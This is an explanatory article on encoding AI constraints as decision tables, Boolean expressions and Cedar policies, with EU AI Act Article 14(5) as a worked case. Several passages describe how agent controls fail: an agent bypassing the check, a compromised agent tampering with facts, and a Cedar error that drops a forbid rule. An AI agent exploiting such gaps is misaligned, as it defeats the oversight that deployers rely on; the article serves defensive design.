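# Machine-checkable rule formats for AI constraints: decision trees, Boolean expressions and finite state machines

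## What a machine-checkable rule is and how a rule engine applies it

A machine-checkable rule is precise enough for a computer program to apply without anyone interpreting it. A program can apply "Refuse any payment above 10,000 euros" if it knows the amount and the currency, but it cannot apply "Refuse unreasonable payments" until someone defines "unreasonable". Banks and tax offices have automated machine-checkable rules for decades. Governments and companies now have a reason to write some of their constraints on AI the same way, because AI systems increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. An agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, can send a payment or delete a file faster than a person can review the request.

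A rule engine is a program that applies such rules. It takes a rule and a set of facts and returns a decision. It is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. A fact is any input to a rule, such as the amount of a payment or the answer to "is this a biometric system?". A fact in this sense can be wrong, and the engine will still use it. A predicate is a test on facts that comes out true or false, such as "the amount is above 10,000".

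### From facts to a decision

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for software that controls agents, sets out the steps. When an agent makes a tool call (a single request to use a tool), software between the agent and the tool intercepts the call and collects the tool's name, the arguments the agent wants to pass, and perhaps the agent's identity and the number of calls so far. The engine then tests its predicates against these facts. Each predicate has three parts: the fact to look up, an operator such as "equals" or "is greater than", and a value to compare with. In the simplest worked example, the fact is the tool's name, the operator is "equals", the value is "execute_code", and the attached action is "deny".

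The engine sorts its rules by priority, tests them in that order and stops at the first one whose predicate is true. That rule's action becomes the decision. If no rule matches, the engine queries any other engines the operator has connected. If none of those returns a decision, it applies a default, which is "allow" unless the policy sets a different one.

A rule engine outputs only a record of whether the call is allowed, the reason, and an entry for the log. Another component has to block the call or let it through. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, strictly separates these two roles. Its engine never touches a network. A separate host program carries out the requested actions and writes the results back as new facts.

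How an engine handles missing facts and errors can change its decision. In Microsoft's draft, a predicate about a missing fact is false, while an unexpected error in the engine leads to a refusal. Suppose a rule denies any request longer than 4,096 tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. If the surrounding software doesn't supply the token count, the predicate is false, the rule does not match, and the default allows the request, although a crash would have blocked it. The rule's author can prevent a missing count from letting a request through by writing a rule that allows requests of at most 4,096 tokens and having the engine refuse whatever no rule permits, a convention called default deny. Handschuh and colleagues instead keep "unknown" as a separate result beside true and false.

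Most rules worth having contain several conditions, and then it matters how they combine. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives the strict version in a few symbols. For a proposed action *a* and required conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, each *C*ᵢ(*a*) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails:

*D*(*a*) = allow, if *C*ᵢ(*a*) = 1 for every *i*; otherwise the action does not go ahead.

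Lavi contrasts this with a score, *S*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(*a*), which adds up weighted signals and permits the action if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose there are four signals between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.25, and the threshold is 0.7. Three perfect signals give 0.75, so the score permits the action even if the fourth signal is zero, whereas the strict rule would block it. Lavi's proof that the two designs differ depends on the other signals being able to reach the threshold without the failed one. If the threshold in this example were 1, all four signals would have to be perfect, and Lavi classes such an all-or-nothing test as a hard constraint rather than a score.

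### Why put such a check beside a language model

A rule engine gives the same answer whenever the facts of a case are the same. Its owner can test it in advance on thousands of invented cases, and an auditor can rerun a decision from last year and get the same result. A company could instead write its rules into a language model's instructions, but language models usually generate text by sampling, so the same question can get different answers. A slight change of wording can also shift the result.

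The usual design therefore splits the work between the model and the rules. In one pattern that Handschuh and colleagues describe, the model reads a document and proposes facts, and rules determine whether to accept each one. A rule might require that the passage quoted as evidence appear in the document. The model's stated confidence does not count as evidence.

However, only the step from facts to decision is deterministic. If a model supplies the facts, it can extract different facts from the same contract on a second reading, which can change the decision. Handschuh and colleagues address this by storing every model answer with its date, model and inputs, and replaying it when an identical request is made. This makes a run repeatable but not necessarily correct. They also report cases in which a model alone did as well as or better than a model combined with a rule engine, so the benefit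 of adding the engine has to be checked for each task.

### Where a rule can fail

When a system with a rule engine does something it should not, the fault may lie in the wording of the rule, the facts given to the engine, or the enforcement of its decision.

Errors in a rule's wording are the hardest to notice. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes an architecture that turns legal duties into checks on a running agent, and warns that a predicate which misses a class of harmful actions leaves a system "auditable against the wrong specification". The logs would show every decision matching the rule as written, even though the rule differs from the law. Besanson therefore does not offer the architecture as a certificate of compliance. Institutions have to decide whether an encoding (a formal version of a legal text) matches the regulator's reading of a duty.

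A correct rule can still give the wrong result if the facts it checks are wrong. The facts may be out of date, for example if nobody has updated a staff list since a reviewer's training lapsed. Microsoft points out that a compromised agent could also tamper with the facts if the software supplying them runs in the same process as the agent. For high-security uses, it recommends evaluating the rules in a separate process or signing the facts cryptographically.

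Enforcement fails when the engine returns "deny" and the action happens anyway, for example because the agent can reach the tool by a route that bypasses the check. In computer security, the component that prevents this has long been called a reference monitor, and it must be small, tamperproof and invoked every time. Besanson tested the idea in a simulated procurement task with 50 random seeds. With exact predicates, the agent committed no violations of the hard constraints. When Besanson added noise to the predicates and failures to the enforcement, the results were consistent with the claim that the remaining violations grow with those error rates and not with the number of opportunities to break a rule. The result is modest because the task was synthetic and using exact predicates avoids the problem of wording, which is most of the difficulty with legal rules.

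### Three uses in AI governance

The oldest and least demanding use of such rules is classification, which means working out which legal duties apply to a system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, a web tool still in beta, is meant to clarify which obligations apply. The Commission's guidance, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, starts with whether the software is an AI system under the Act and what purpose its provider has specified. A person supplies these facts and has time to consult a lawyer before acting on the result.

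A rule engine must allow or refuse each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs, usually using facts that other software has gathered. A wrong "allow" takes effect at once, leaving no time to correct it, and some actions, such as a payment to a fraudster, are hard to undo.

The remaining use is checking, after the fact, whether somebody met a duty. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if a person has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An engine can check these limits by subtracting one date from another. A provider that learned of an incident on 1 March and reported it on 14 March met the 15-day limit but would have missed the 10-day one. But the article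 also requires a report "immediately" once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. A report on day 13 may therefore be late even if the 15-day limit applies, and an engine cannot detect this by subtracting dates.

### A test case: Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Its fifth paragraph adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, in which a system establishes who somebody is by comparing, say, a face or a voice with a database. The safeguard exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, a copy of the explanatory note in the Act's preamble. The wording of Annex III in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes from this category systems whose sole purpose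 is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, following the consolidated version on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, as of 27 July 2026. The oversight measures for these systems must ensure that the deployer (the organisation using the system) takes no action or decision on the basis of an identification unless "at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. Strictly, the paragraph regulates the measures that the provider builds in or the deployer puts in place. A software gate that blocks the deployer's action until two people have confirmed the match is one such measure,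 and the natural one to write as a rule.

The paragraph keeps its original wording. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes Articles 11 and 17 but not Article 14. It does postpone the date the paragraph starts to apply, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

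Five features make this short text a demanding test for any format.

| Feature | Where it sits in the text | What a rule engine needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A count | "at least two" people | How many people have confirmed this identification |
| An order in time | No action "unless" the confirmations have taken place | When each confirmation and the action happened |
| A comparison of identities | "separately verified and confirmed" | Who made each confirmation |
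| A vague term | "necessary competence, training and authority" | Somebody's judgement about each person |
| An exception | Law enforcement, migration, border control, asylum | The use, and what the applicable law considers disproportionate |

*Biometrics*, a European Commission guidance page on this part of the Act, lists face and voice recognition that identifies public figures in media archives among the systems in scope. Suppose such a system identifies a politician in old footage at 10:00, and an agent prepares to publish a caption naming her. Anna, an archivist, confirms the match at 10:04, forgets she has done so, and confirms it again at 10:06. At 10:10 the agent requests permission to publish. The log holds two confirmations, so a rule that only counts entries would allow the caption. A rule that compares identities would block it, because both confirmations came from Anna. Ben confirms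 the match at 10:12, and a new request at 10:15 passes, provided he and Anna are both competent. If the agent had published at 10:10 anyway, Ben's later confirmation would not have undone the breach.

Under Recital 73, the two people may come from one organisation or several, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic entries in the system's logs could be enough as a record. The recital does not specify whether Ben may see Anna's verdict before giving his own. Two user accounts also do not prove that there were two people.

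The vague term "necessary competence" is harder to formalize. An encoder, the person or model writing the formal version, can replace it with something checkable, such as a training certificate less than two years old. That gives the engine a clear predicate but adds a two-year limit that the legislator never enacted. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports the same problem elsewhere in Article 14, where it remains difficult to define clear standards for when oversight is truly "effective" or when overseers sufficiently understand a system's limitations. Legal theorists call this kind of vagueness in legal terms "open texture".

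The exception covers police use only if Union or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. The same request can therefore require different decisions in two member states, and an encoding that records only whether the use is for law enforcement will get some of them wrong.

Practitioners disagree about how to encode rules. Advocates of decision trees and decision tables want a sequence of questions, or a table of cases, that a lawyer can check line by line. Others prefer Boolean expressions, which join predicates with "and", "or" and "not", because software can evaluate them quickly and analyse them mathematically. Policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar use these expressions. Advocates of finite state machines argue that a rule about the order of events needs a format that keeps track of what has already happened. Designers of languages built for legal text want code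 that follows the statute's own arrangement of general rule and exception. Sceptics hold that applying terms like "necessary competence" takes judgement that none of these formats can supply.

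## The case for decision trees and decision tables

Much regulation consists of short tests with a definite consequence. For example, if a building stands in a protected area, its owner needs a permit to alter it. People who favour decision trees and decision tables argue that most regulatory logic is this simple and rarely needs a more powerful format, so it should be kept in a form that lawyers and officials can read and correct without a programmer.

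A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer selects the next question, until a branch ends in a decision. A decision table puts the same kind of logic in rows, each pairing a combination of facts with a decision. Vanthienen argues in *The History of Modeling Decisions using Tables (Part 1)* that tables can hold complex decisions compactly and are "easy to check for completeness, consistency, and correctness".

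### How a decision table works

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes a standard for decision tables called *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN; version 1.5, 2024). In a DMN table, some columns hold the facts to test and another holds the decision. A row matches a case if every fact satisfies the row's entry for it, so each row is a series of tests joined by "and". A dash means the fact is irrelevant to that row.

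The following table is an invented policy for an agent that sends payments.

| Row | Amount (euros) | Earlier payments to this recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1,000 | – | Allow |
| 2 | Up to 10,000 | None | Ask a person |
| 3 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | Three or more | Allow |
| 4 | Over 10,000 | – | Refuse |

Suppose the agent wants to send 500 euros to a recipient it has never paid before. Rows 1 and 2 both match, and their decisions differ. What happens next depends on the table's hit policy, a setting for cases that match more than one row:

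- UNIQUE, the default, forbids overlapping rows, so this table is invalid under it.
- ANY permits overlaps only where the matching rows agree. Here they disagree, which leaves the result undefined.
- FIRST returns the decision of the earliest matching row, which is "allow".
- COLLECT returns every matching decision, here both "allow" and "ask a person", and other software has to reconcile them. If the outputs are numbers, COLLECT can instead return their sum, minimum, maximum or count.

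Under FIRST, swapping rows 1 and 2 would send the same payment to a person for approval, even though neither row's wording changes. OMG therefore does not consider FIRST good practice. A reader cannot tell what a row does without reading all the rows above it, so the table is hard to validate by hand. FIRST remains common because it settles every conflict automatically, and the Microsoft engine described earlier also stops at its first match.

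The standard offers an alternative called PRIORITY, which ranks the decisions instead of the rows. If the author ranks "refuse" above "ask a person" and "ask a person" above "allow", the 500-euro payment goes to a person whatever the order of the rows. Both policies have trouble with missing facts. Wijngaard describes the problem in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, a report filed with OMG. When facts arrive one at a time, a low-priority row may produce a decision while a row above it still lacks a fact, and the decision can change once that fact comes in.

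### Checking a table for gaps and overlaps

The payment table also has a gap. If the agent wants to send 5,000 euros to somebody it has paid twice before, no row matches. A careful reader can find this gap in a four-row table but would struggle to find it in a table with a thousand rows.

In *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016), Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues automated the search for overlaps and gaps by treating each row as a rectangle. In the payment table, the amount would run along one axis and the number of earlier payments along the other. Two rows overlap if their rectangles do, and a gap is any area that no rectangle covers. Each further column adds a dimension. The algorithm moves along one axis and stops wherever a row's range begins or ends. At each stop, it repeats the procedure on the next column, using only the rows that apply there.

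Applied to the payment table, the method goes as follows:

- Up to 1,000 euros, rows 1 and 2 are active. Row 1 covers any number of earlier payments and row 2 covers zero, so they overlap at zero.
- From there to 10,000 euros, rows 2 and 3 are active. They cover zero payments and three or more, which leaves out one and two.
- Above 10,000 euros, only row 4 is active, and it covers everything.

The author could make the table satisfy UNIQUE by limiting row 1 to recipients with at least one earlier payment and starting row 3 at one payment instead of three. The algorithm shows only that someone has to decide whether a single earlier payment makes a recipient trustworthy, and that decision is a matter of policy.

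Calvanese and colleagues tested their method on nine tables of about 500 to 1,500 rows, which they derived from a peer-to-peer lender's loan data. They altered a tenth of the rows to create overlaps and gaps. The slowest table to check had 1,496 rows and seven columns of facts. On a single processor core, it took about 31 seconds to find the overlaps and about 18 to find the gaps, which is fast enough to run the check after every edit.

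The tables had no errors before the alterations because they came from decision trees. The researchers had written each path through a tree, from the first question to a decision, as one row of a table. Every case follows exactly one path through a tree, so it matches exactly one row of the resulting table. An author who starts with a tree therefore gets a table without gaps or overlaps.

The guarantee applies only to the facts the table lists. If the payment policy should also have covered sanctioned recipients, the algorithm would still pass the repaired table as complete.

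### The Dutch permit models

The Dutch government already runs environmental regulation in this form. Citizens and businesses use DMN models every day through the Omgevingsloket, its portal for environmental permits. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) released a dataset of 95 of these models to test whether a language model could generate them from the law. Fifty of them determine whether an activity is exempt, falls under general rules, requires a notification or needs a permit. The other 45 check whether a notification or permit application meets the submission requirements. The files link each model to the legal articles behind it, so an official can trace a result back to the law.

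A model consists of linked nodes, which are input facts, decision tables and a final result. The average model has about 29 nodes, including 10 inputs, and 66 rules, which are the rows of its tables. The number of rules varies widely, with a standard deviation of 106. About 90% of the rules test a single condition.

One of the smaller models concerns wind turbines. It determines whether somebody who plans to build one must notify the authorities beforehand or only has to follow the general rules. The user answers four yes-or-no questions:

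- Does the turbine generate electricity?
- Is its rotor more than two metres in diameter?
- Does it belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines?
- Does it stand in the North Sea?

The duty to notify applies only if the answers are yes, yes, no and no. A farmer who puts up a single electricity-generating turbine must notify the authorities if it has a five-metre rotor, but not if the rotor is one and a half metres. Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways, only one of which triggers the duty, and an official could check all 16 in a few minutes.

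The wind-turbine model also shows why the 90% figure makes the law look simpler than it is. Each of the four answers first passes unchanged through its own table, and another table then combines them. Graus found that such pass-through tables account for 55% of the nodes in the first group of models and 45% in the second. They reflect a modelling convention that marks the stages from user input to validation. Every rule in them has a single condition, so they raise the share of simple rules for reasons unrelated to the law. A closer look at 24 models from the first group also showed that 17 contained an input permanently set to "false", so they produced a constant output.

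The Dutch models are good evidence that linked tables can express real regulation at national scale. The models are shallow, with the longest path through each averaging between four and five steps. They are weaker evidence about regulation in general, because permit rules are easier to turn into yes-or-no questions than, say, a duty to act fairly.

### A decision tree for the AI Act's risk classes

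In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) present the closest counterpart for AI law, a decision tree that classifies systems under the EU AI Act. They derived it from the final text of the Act, put it into a web tool and had two legal experts validate it. The table below combines some of the tree's eleven questions.

| Question | Source in the Act | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
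| Does anyone sell or use the system in the EU, does anyone use its outputs there, or does it affect people there? | Article 2 | If not, out of scope |
| Does an exemption apply, for example for military or scientific use? | Article 2 | If so, out of scope |
| Does it produce outputs from inputs with some autonomy, and infer them instead of only following fixed rules? | Article 3(1) | If not, out of scope |
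| Does its intended purpose include a prohibited practice, such as social scoring? | Article 5 | If so, unacceptable risk |
| Do certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess the system, or a product in which it is a safety component? | Article 6(1), Annex I | If so, high risk |
| Does it serve one of the listed sensitive uses? | Article 6(2), Annex III | If so, high risk unless the next exception applies |
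| Does it meet a condition for exemption, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, without profiling people? | Article 6(3) | If so, the listed use does not make it high risk |
| Does it interact directly with people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits? | Article 50(1) to (3) | If so, limited risk |

A system that is within scope and fits none of the risk categories is low risk.

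The Act is usually described as having four risk levels. Schnitzer and colleagues had to depart from that scheme in two ways, one of which was to add an "out of scope" outcome for software that does not meet the Act's definition of an AI system or falls under an exclusion. Without this outcome, a military system would have to be classified as "low risk", although the Act does not apply to it.

A system can also fall into two categories at once, because it can meet both the criteria for high risk in Article 6 and those for limited risk in Article 50. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is used for recruitment, one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, and also interacts directly with people. A tree that stopped at "high risk" would leave out the provider's transparency duties in Article 50. In DMN terms, the classification needs the COLLECT hit policy, because FIRST would return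 only one of the two categories.

The tree is easy to follow, but some of its questions involve a lot of law. The one about product laws refers to 20 pieces of EU legislation, and practitioners who tried the tool struggled with terms such as "safety component".

### Article 14(5) as a tree

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) can be written as four questions about a proposed action. "Allow" means only that Article 14(5) does not prevent the action.

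1. Does the action rest on an identification by a high-risk remote biometric identification system? If no, allow. If yes, go to question 2.
2. Does the deployer use the system for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum? If no, go to question 4. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Does Union or national law consider the two-person check disproportionate for this use? If yes, allow. If no, go to question 4.
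4. Have at least two different people with the necessary competence, training and authority separately verified and confirmed the identification? If yes, allow. If no, refuse.

In the archive example, the agent first asks to publish its caption at 10:10. The answer to question 1 is yes and to question 2 is no, which leads to question 4. Anna has confirmed the match twice, but nobody else has, so the decision is "refuse". When the agent asks again at 10:15, Ben has confirmed it too, so the decision is "allow" if both are competent.

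A lawyer can check each question against the wording of the paragraph and correct it. However, question 4 reduces the hardest parts of the provision to one yes-or-no answer. Before the engine can use the tree, other software has to read the log and recognise that two of the entries came from Anna, and somebody has to judge whether she and Ben are competent. The tree keeps no record of earlier events, so whoever supplies the facts has to count only the confirmations that came before the request.

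### Fixed order and repeated questions

The main objection to trees is that they fix the order of the questions and repeat some of them. Both problems appear even in this small example. Questions 2 and 3 in the list above can both lead to question 4, but branches of a strict tree never rejoin, so the encoder has to write question 4 twice, once for ordinary deployers and once for police forces whose law does not waive the check. If somebody later amends only one copy, the two groups end up under different rules. In larger trees the repeated part may be a long series of questions. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, cite earlier work that lists repeated subtrees among the features that make trees harder to understand.

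The fixed order can also require unnecessary answers. If two qualified officers have already confirmed a match, the action is lawful under this paragraph whatever the answer to question 3, yet the police force must still work out whether the check is disproportionate under its national law. The encoder could move question 4 to the front. A "yes" would then settle the matter, and the repetition would disappear because the other three questions would follow only after a "no". However, every assessment would then start with a question about confirmations, even for actions that have nothing to do with biometrics.

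Advocates of tables reply that linked tables avoid both problems. In DMN, the result of one table can serve as a fact in another. Vanthienen, in *Modeling Decision Table Structures*, recommends this for decisions that contain smaller decisions, because a single table for all of them would become too large or too difficult to maintain. For Article 14(5), one table can use the answers to questions 1 to 3 to determine whether the two-person check applies. Another takes that result and decides:

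| Does the two-person check apply? | Have two qualified people confirmed? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Yes | No | Refuse |

The requirement now appears in one place, so an amendment to it reaches every deployer. The columns can be evaluated in any order, so software may look up the confirmations before anyone considers the exception. The encoder could add a table that determines who counts as qualified, which would give lawyers one place to debate training certificates.

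The reply is correct but incomplete, because linking makes the reader follow a decision from table to table. In the Dutch models, a typical chain from input to output has three or four nodes, only one of which contains any real logic. Someone who wants to know why the portal required a notification may have to open several tables that add nothing to the decision.

### How well people read tables and trees

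The case for this family of formats depends on people being able to read them. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested that in a controlled experiment. They gave inexperienced students problems about credit scoring and presented the logic in one of four formats:

- decision tables in which each case gets the result of one row
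- decision trees with two branches at each question
- if-then rules that test one fact at a time
- "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several facts in a weighted sum

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports a study in which students classified new applicants and answered questions about the model's logic, such as whether a general statement about applicants was true. The researchers measured the students' accuracy, response time and confidence, and varied the size of the rules over seven levels.

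*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) reports that decision tables did best on speed, accuracy and confidence. Larger models made the students slower, less accurate and less confident. Piltaver and colleagues add that answering questions about the logic was considerably harder than classifying a new case. The experiment gave only limited support to the idea that the best format depends on the task.

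Vanthienen, whose articles make the case for tables, co-authored the experiment. That does not invalidate the result, but other researchers have reached different ones. In *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (1992), Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues had people work through investment strategies and found that they interpreted conditional logic better from a tree than from a hierarchical table. *Visualizing Rule Sets* also describes a comparison in which people picked out specific conditions better from structured if-then-else text than from either trees or tables.

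These experiments give advocates little reason to insist on tables over trees. The effect of size matters more for law, because it suggests that an encoding readable at four rows may not be readable at 66, the Dutch average. Besides classifying individual cases, a lawyer reviewing an encoding must judge whether the logic as a whole matches the statute, which is similar to the kind of question the students found hardest. Lawyers know their subject far better than those students knew credit scoring, so they may cope better, but they would also have to notice what the encoder left out.

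## The case for Boolean expressions

Advocates of Boolean expressions want software to prove which requests a rule permits before anyone uses it, as well as check tables for gaps and overlaps. A program can do this by rearranging the rule like an equation, because predicates joined by "and", "or" and "not" obey algebraic laws. Advocates also want each test to be stateless, so that it depends only on the current request. An auditor can then rerun a decision from one log entry without reconstructing what the system did earlier.

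Agents have made the argument more pressing because they act so often. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation by Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), that an agent that errs on 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.) A rule engine would block the errors that break a rule, though it would not make the agent more accurate.

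### Permit and forbid rules

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of the approach. It describes an open-source policy language that AWS created, and most of the paper's authors worked there. Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids a request. It has a scope (who is asking, for which action, on which resource) and optional conditions that begin with "when" or "unless". The engine negates the "unless" conditions, then joins the scope and all the conditions with "and" to form a single Boolean expression.

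Suppose *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the permit rules and *F*₁ to *F*ₘ the forbid rules. The decision on a request is then:

*allow* = (*P*₁ or … or *P*ₙ) and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₘ)

If no permit rule is true, the first bracket is false and the engine refuses, which is called default deny. If any forbid rule is true, the engine refuses even if a permit rule is also true, so "forbid overrides permit". The order of the rules makes no difference because "A or B" has the same value as "B or A". In the payment table, swapping two rows changed the outcome for a 500-euro payment to a new recipient. With Boolean rules, if a permit covers payments up to 1,000 euros and a forbid covers new recipients, the engine refuses that payment whichever rule comes first.

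This makes it safe to add prohibitions. A security team can write a new forbid rule without reading the existing permits, because none of them can override it. The same property makes exceptions awkward, since an author has to edit the forbid rule itself to add one. The formula also has only two outcomes, so it can't express "ask a person", which the payment table used. The surrounding software would have to treat some refusals as requests for approval.

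### Article 14(5) as an expression

The two-person rule needs four predicates, which match the four questions of the decision tree:

- *B*: the action rests on a high-risk remote biometric identification
- *L*: the use is law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum
- *D*: the law considers the two-person check disproportionate for that use
- *T*: at least two different qualified people have separately confirmed the identification

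As one expression, the rule is:

*allow* = (not *B*) or (*L* and *D*) or *T*

*T* appears once, and the encoder does not need to order the questions to avoid repeating it. Of the 16 possible combinations of answers, the expression rules out the three in which *B* is true, *T* is false, and at least one of *L* and *D* is false. In the archive example, *B* is true and *L* is false. *T* is false at 10:10, when only Anna has confirmed the match, and true at 10:15, after Ben has confirmed it too.

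The permit-forbid version is closer to the law, because Article 14(5) prohibits something and authorises nothing. The deployer grants the permission, and the article limits it. In Cedar, a first attempt might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Publish", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Publish", resource)
when { context.restsOnBiometricMatch }
unless {
  (context.exemptUse && context.checkDisproportionate) ||
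  (context.reviewer1 != context.reviewer2 &&
   context.reviewer1 in Team::"qualified" &&
   context.reviewer2 in Team::"qualified")
};
```

Here "&&" means "and", "||" means "or", and "context" is a record of facts about the request that the application supplies. The grammar that Cutler and colleagues publish has no operator for counting the members of a set, so the application passes two names and the rule compares them. At 10:10 both names are Anna's and the engine refuses. By 10:15 the log holds three confirmations, two from Anna and one from Ben. If the application passes the first two, the engine wrongly refuses again. The application therefore has to look for two different people itself, which puts that part of the legal rule in ordinary code outside the policy.

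This version also has a dangerous bug. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any rule that raises an error. Suppose only Anna has confirmed the match, so the application supplies no second name. Looking up "reviewer2" raises an error, the engine ignores the forbid rule but still applies the permit rule, and the agent publishes the caption after a single confirmation. Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a list of the facts an application can supply, catches the mistake if that list marks the second name as optional. It then requires the rule to test first whether the name exists. With that test, a missing name makes the "unless" part false, so the forbid rule blocks publication.

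An encoder could instead write the single expression as the condition of one permit rule. An error would then remove the only permission, so the engine would refuse. But any other permit rule that covered publishing would allow the caption regardless of Article 14(5). The two versions are logically equivalent, but they behave differently when a fact is missing or somebody adds a rule.

### XACML, Rego, Cedar and CEL

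The main policy languages differ in what an author may write and in how they settle conflicts between rules.

XACML, an older standard based on the XML document format, lets the author choose a "combining algorithm". When one rule permits a request and another denies it, "deny-overrides" refuses the request, as Cedar would, while "permit-overrides" allows it. "First-applicable" follows the earlier rule, so order matters again. As with the hit policies of a decision table, a reader has to know which algorithm applies to interpret the rules. XACML treats an error as a separate result, "indeterminate", whereas Cedar drops the rule. Cutler and colleagues say that XACML's syntax can be hard to read and that existing analysis tools handle only parts of the language.

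Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine. It descends from Datalog, a logic language for querying data, and gives authors much more freedom. A Rego rule can collect the names in the confirmation log, drop duplicates and count the rest, so it could compute most of *T* without help from the application. However, Rego has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so each author has to define them and later readers have to work out the definitions. Comparing two policies automatically is also much harder, because no program can determine for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent.

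Cedar gives up some of that freedom. It has fixed permit and forbid rules, groups that can contain other groups, and no general loops.

The Common Expression Language (CEL), from Google, is the most minimal of the four. A rule author writes one expression, and the program that embeds CEL determines what to do with the result. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, uses CEL to check proposed changes to a cluster. The one-line version of Article 14(5) could be written in CEL almost unchanged, and CEL can count the items in a list. But CEL leaves default deny and the handling of conflicting rules to the embedding program.

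### Speed and proof

Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar against Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source system that derives permissions from relationships between users and resources. They used three sample applications, generated 100,000 random requests for each data point, and checked that all three engines returned the same decisions. The table gives the ratio of median times, averaged over all input sizes.

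| Application | Cedar compared with OpenFGA | Cedar compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| File sharing, modelled on Google Drive | 28.7 times faster | 60.4 times faster |
| Code hosting, modelled on GitHub | 34.4 times faster | 80.8 times faster |
| To-do lists | 35.2 times faster | 42.8 times faster |

Cedar also slowed down less than Rego as the data grew. When the file-sharing application went from 5 to 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds and Rego's rose from 76 to 676.

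The test suited Cedar because all three applications depend on groups within groups, which Cedar supports directly and a Rego author has to program. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales far better if the application works out the memberships beforehand, though this moves logic out of the policy. They also note that the OpenFGA data store they used is mainly for debugging. The figures come from Cedar 3.0.1, and Cedar's guide now covers version 4.5. The gap hardly matters for agents, because a language model usually takes far longer than 676 microseconds to compose the tool call.

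The verification results are more relevant to law. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the design has the following properties:

- If any forbid rule is true, the engine refuses the request.
- If no permit rule is true, the engine refuses the request.
- When the engine skips rules as irrelevant to a request, none of the skipped rules could have applied.
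- A rule that passes the validator cannot fail because of a mismatched type or an undeclared attribute, provided the application supplies the facts it promised.

Writing the proofs exposed several bugs. The proofs do not directly cover the engine that customers run, which is a separate program written in another language, Rust, so the team feeds random inputs to both versions and compares the outputs. This has uncovered nearly two dozen more bugs. A less carefully built engine presumably contains bugs that nobody has found.

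### Asking what a new policy permits

The strongest argument for Boolean expressions is that software can compare two policies over every possible request. It can check whether a new policy permits anything the old one refused by testing whether any combination of facts makes "new and not old" true.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* has an example small enough to do by hand. An agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless they include a limited-edition product. Somebody edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. Adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. Let *Q* mean "at least 50 items", *E* "includes a limited edition" and *H* "more than 200 items":

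- *old* = *Q* and not *E*
- *new* = *Q* and not (*E* and *H*)
- *new* and not *old* = *Q* and not (*E* and *H*) and (not *Q* or *E*)

*Q* has to be true, so the last bracket can hold only if *E* is true. *E* and *H* cannot both be true, so *H* has to be false. What remains is "*Q* and *E* and not *H*", a limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items. Listing the cases gives the same result:

| Items ordered | Limited edition? | Old policy | New policy |
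|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Under 50 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 to 200 | No | Allow | Allow |
| 50 to 200 | Yes | Refuse | Allow |
| Over 200 | No | Allow | Allow |
| Over 200 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |

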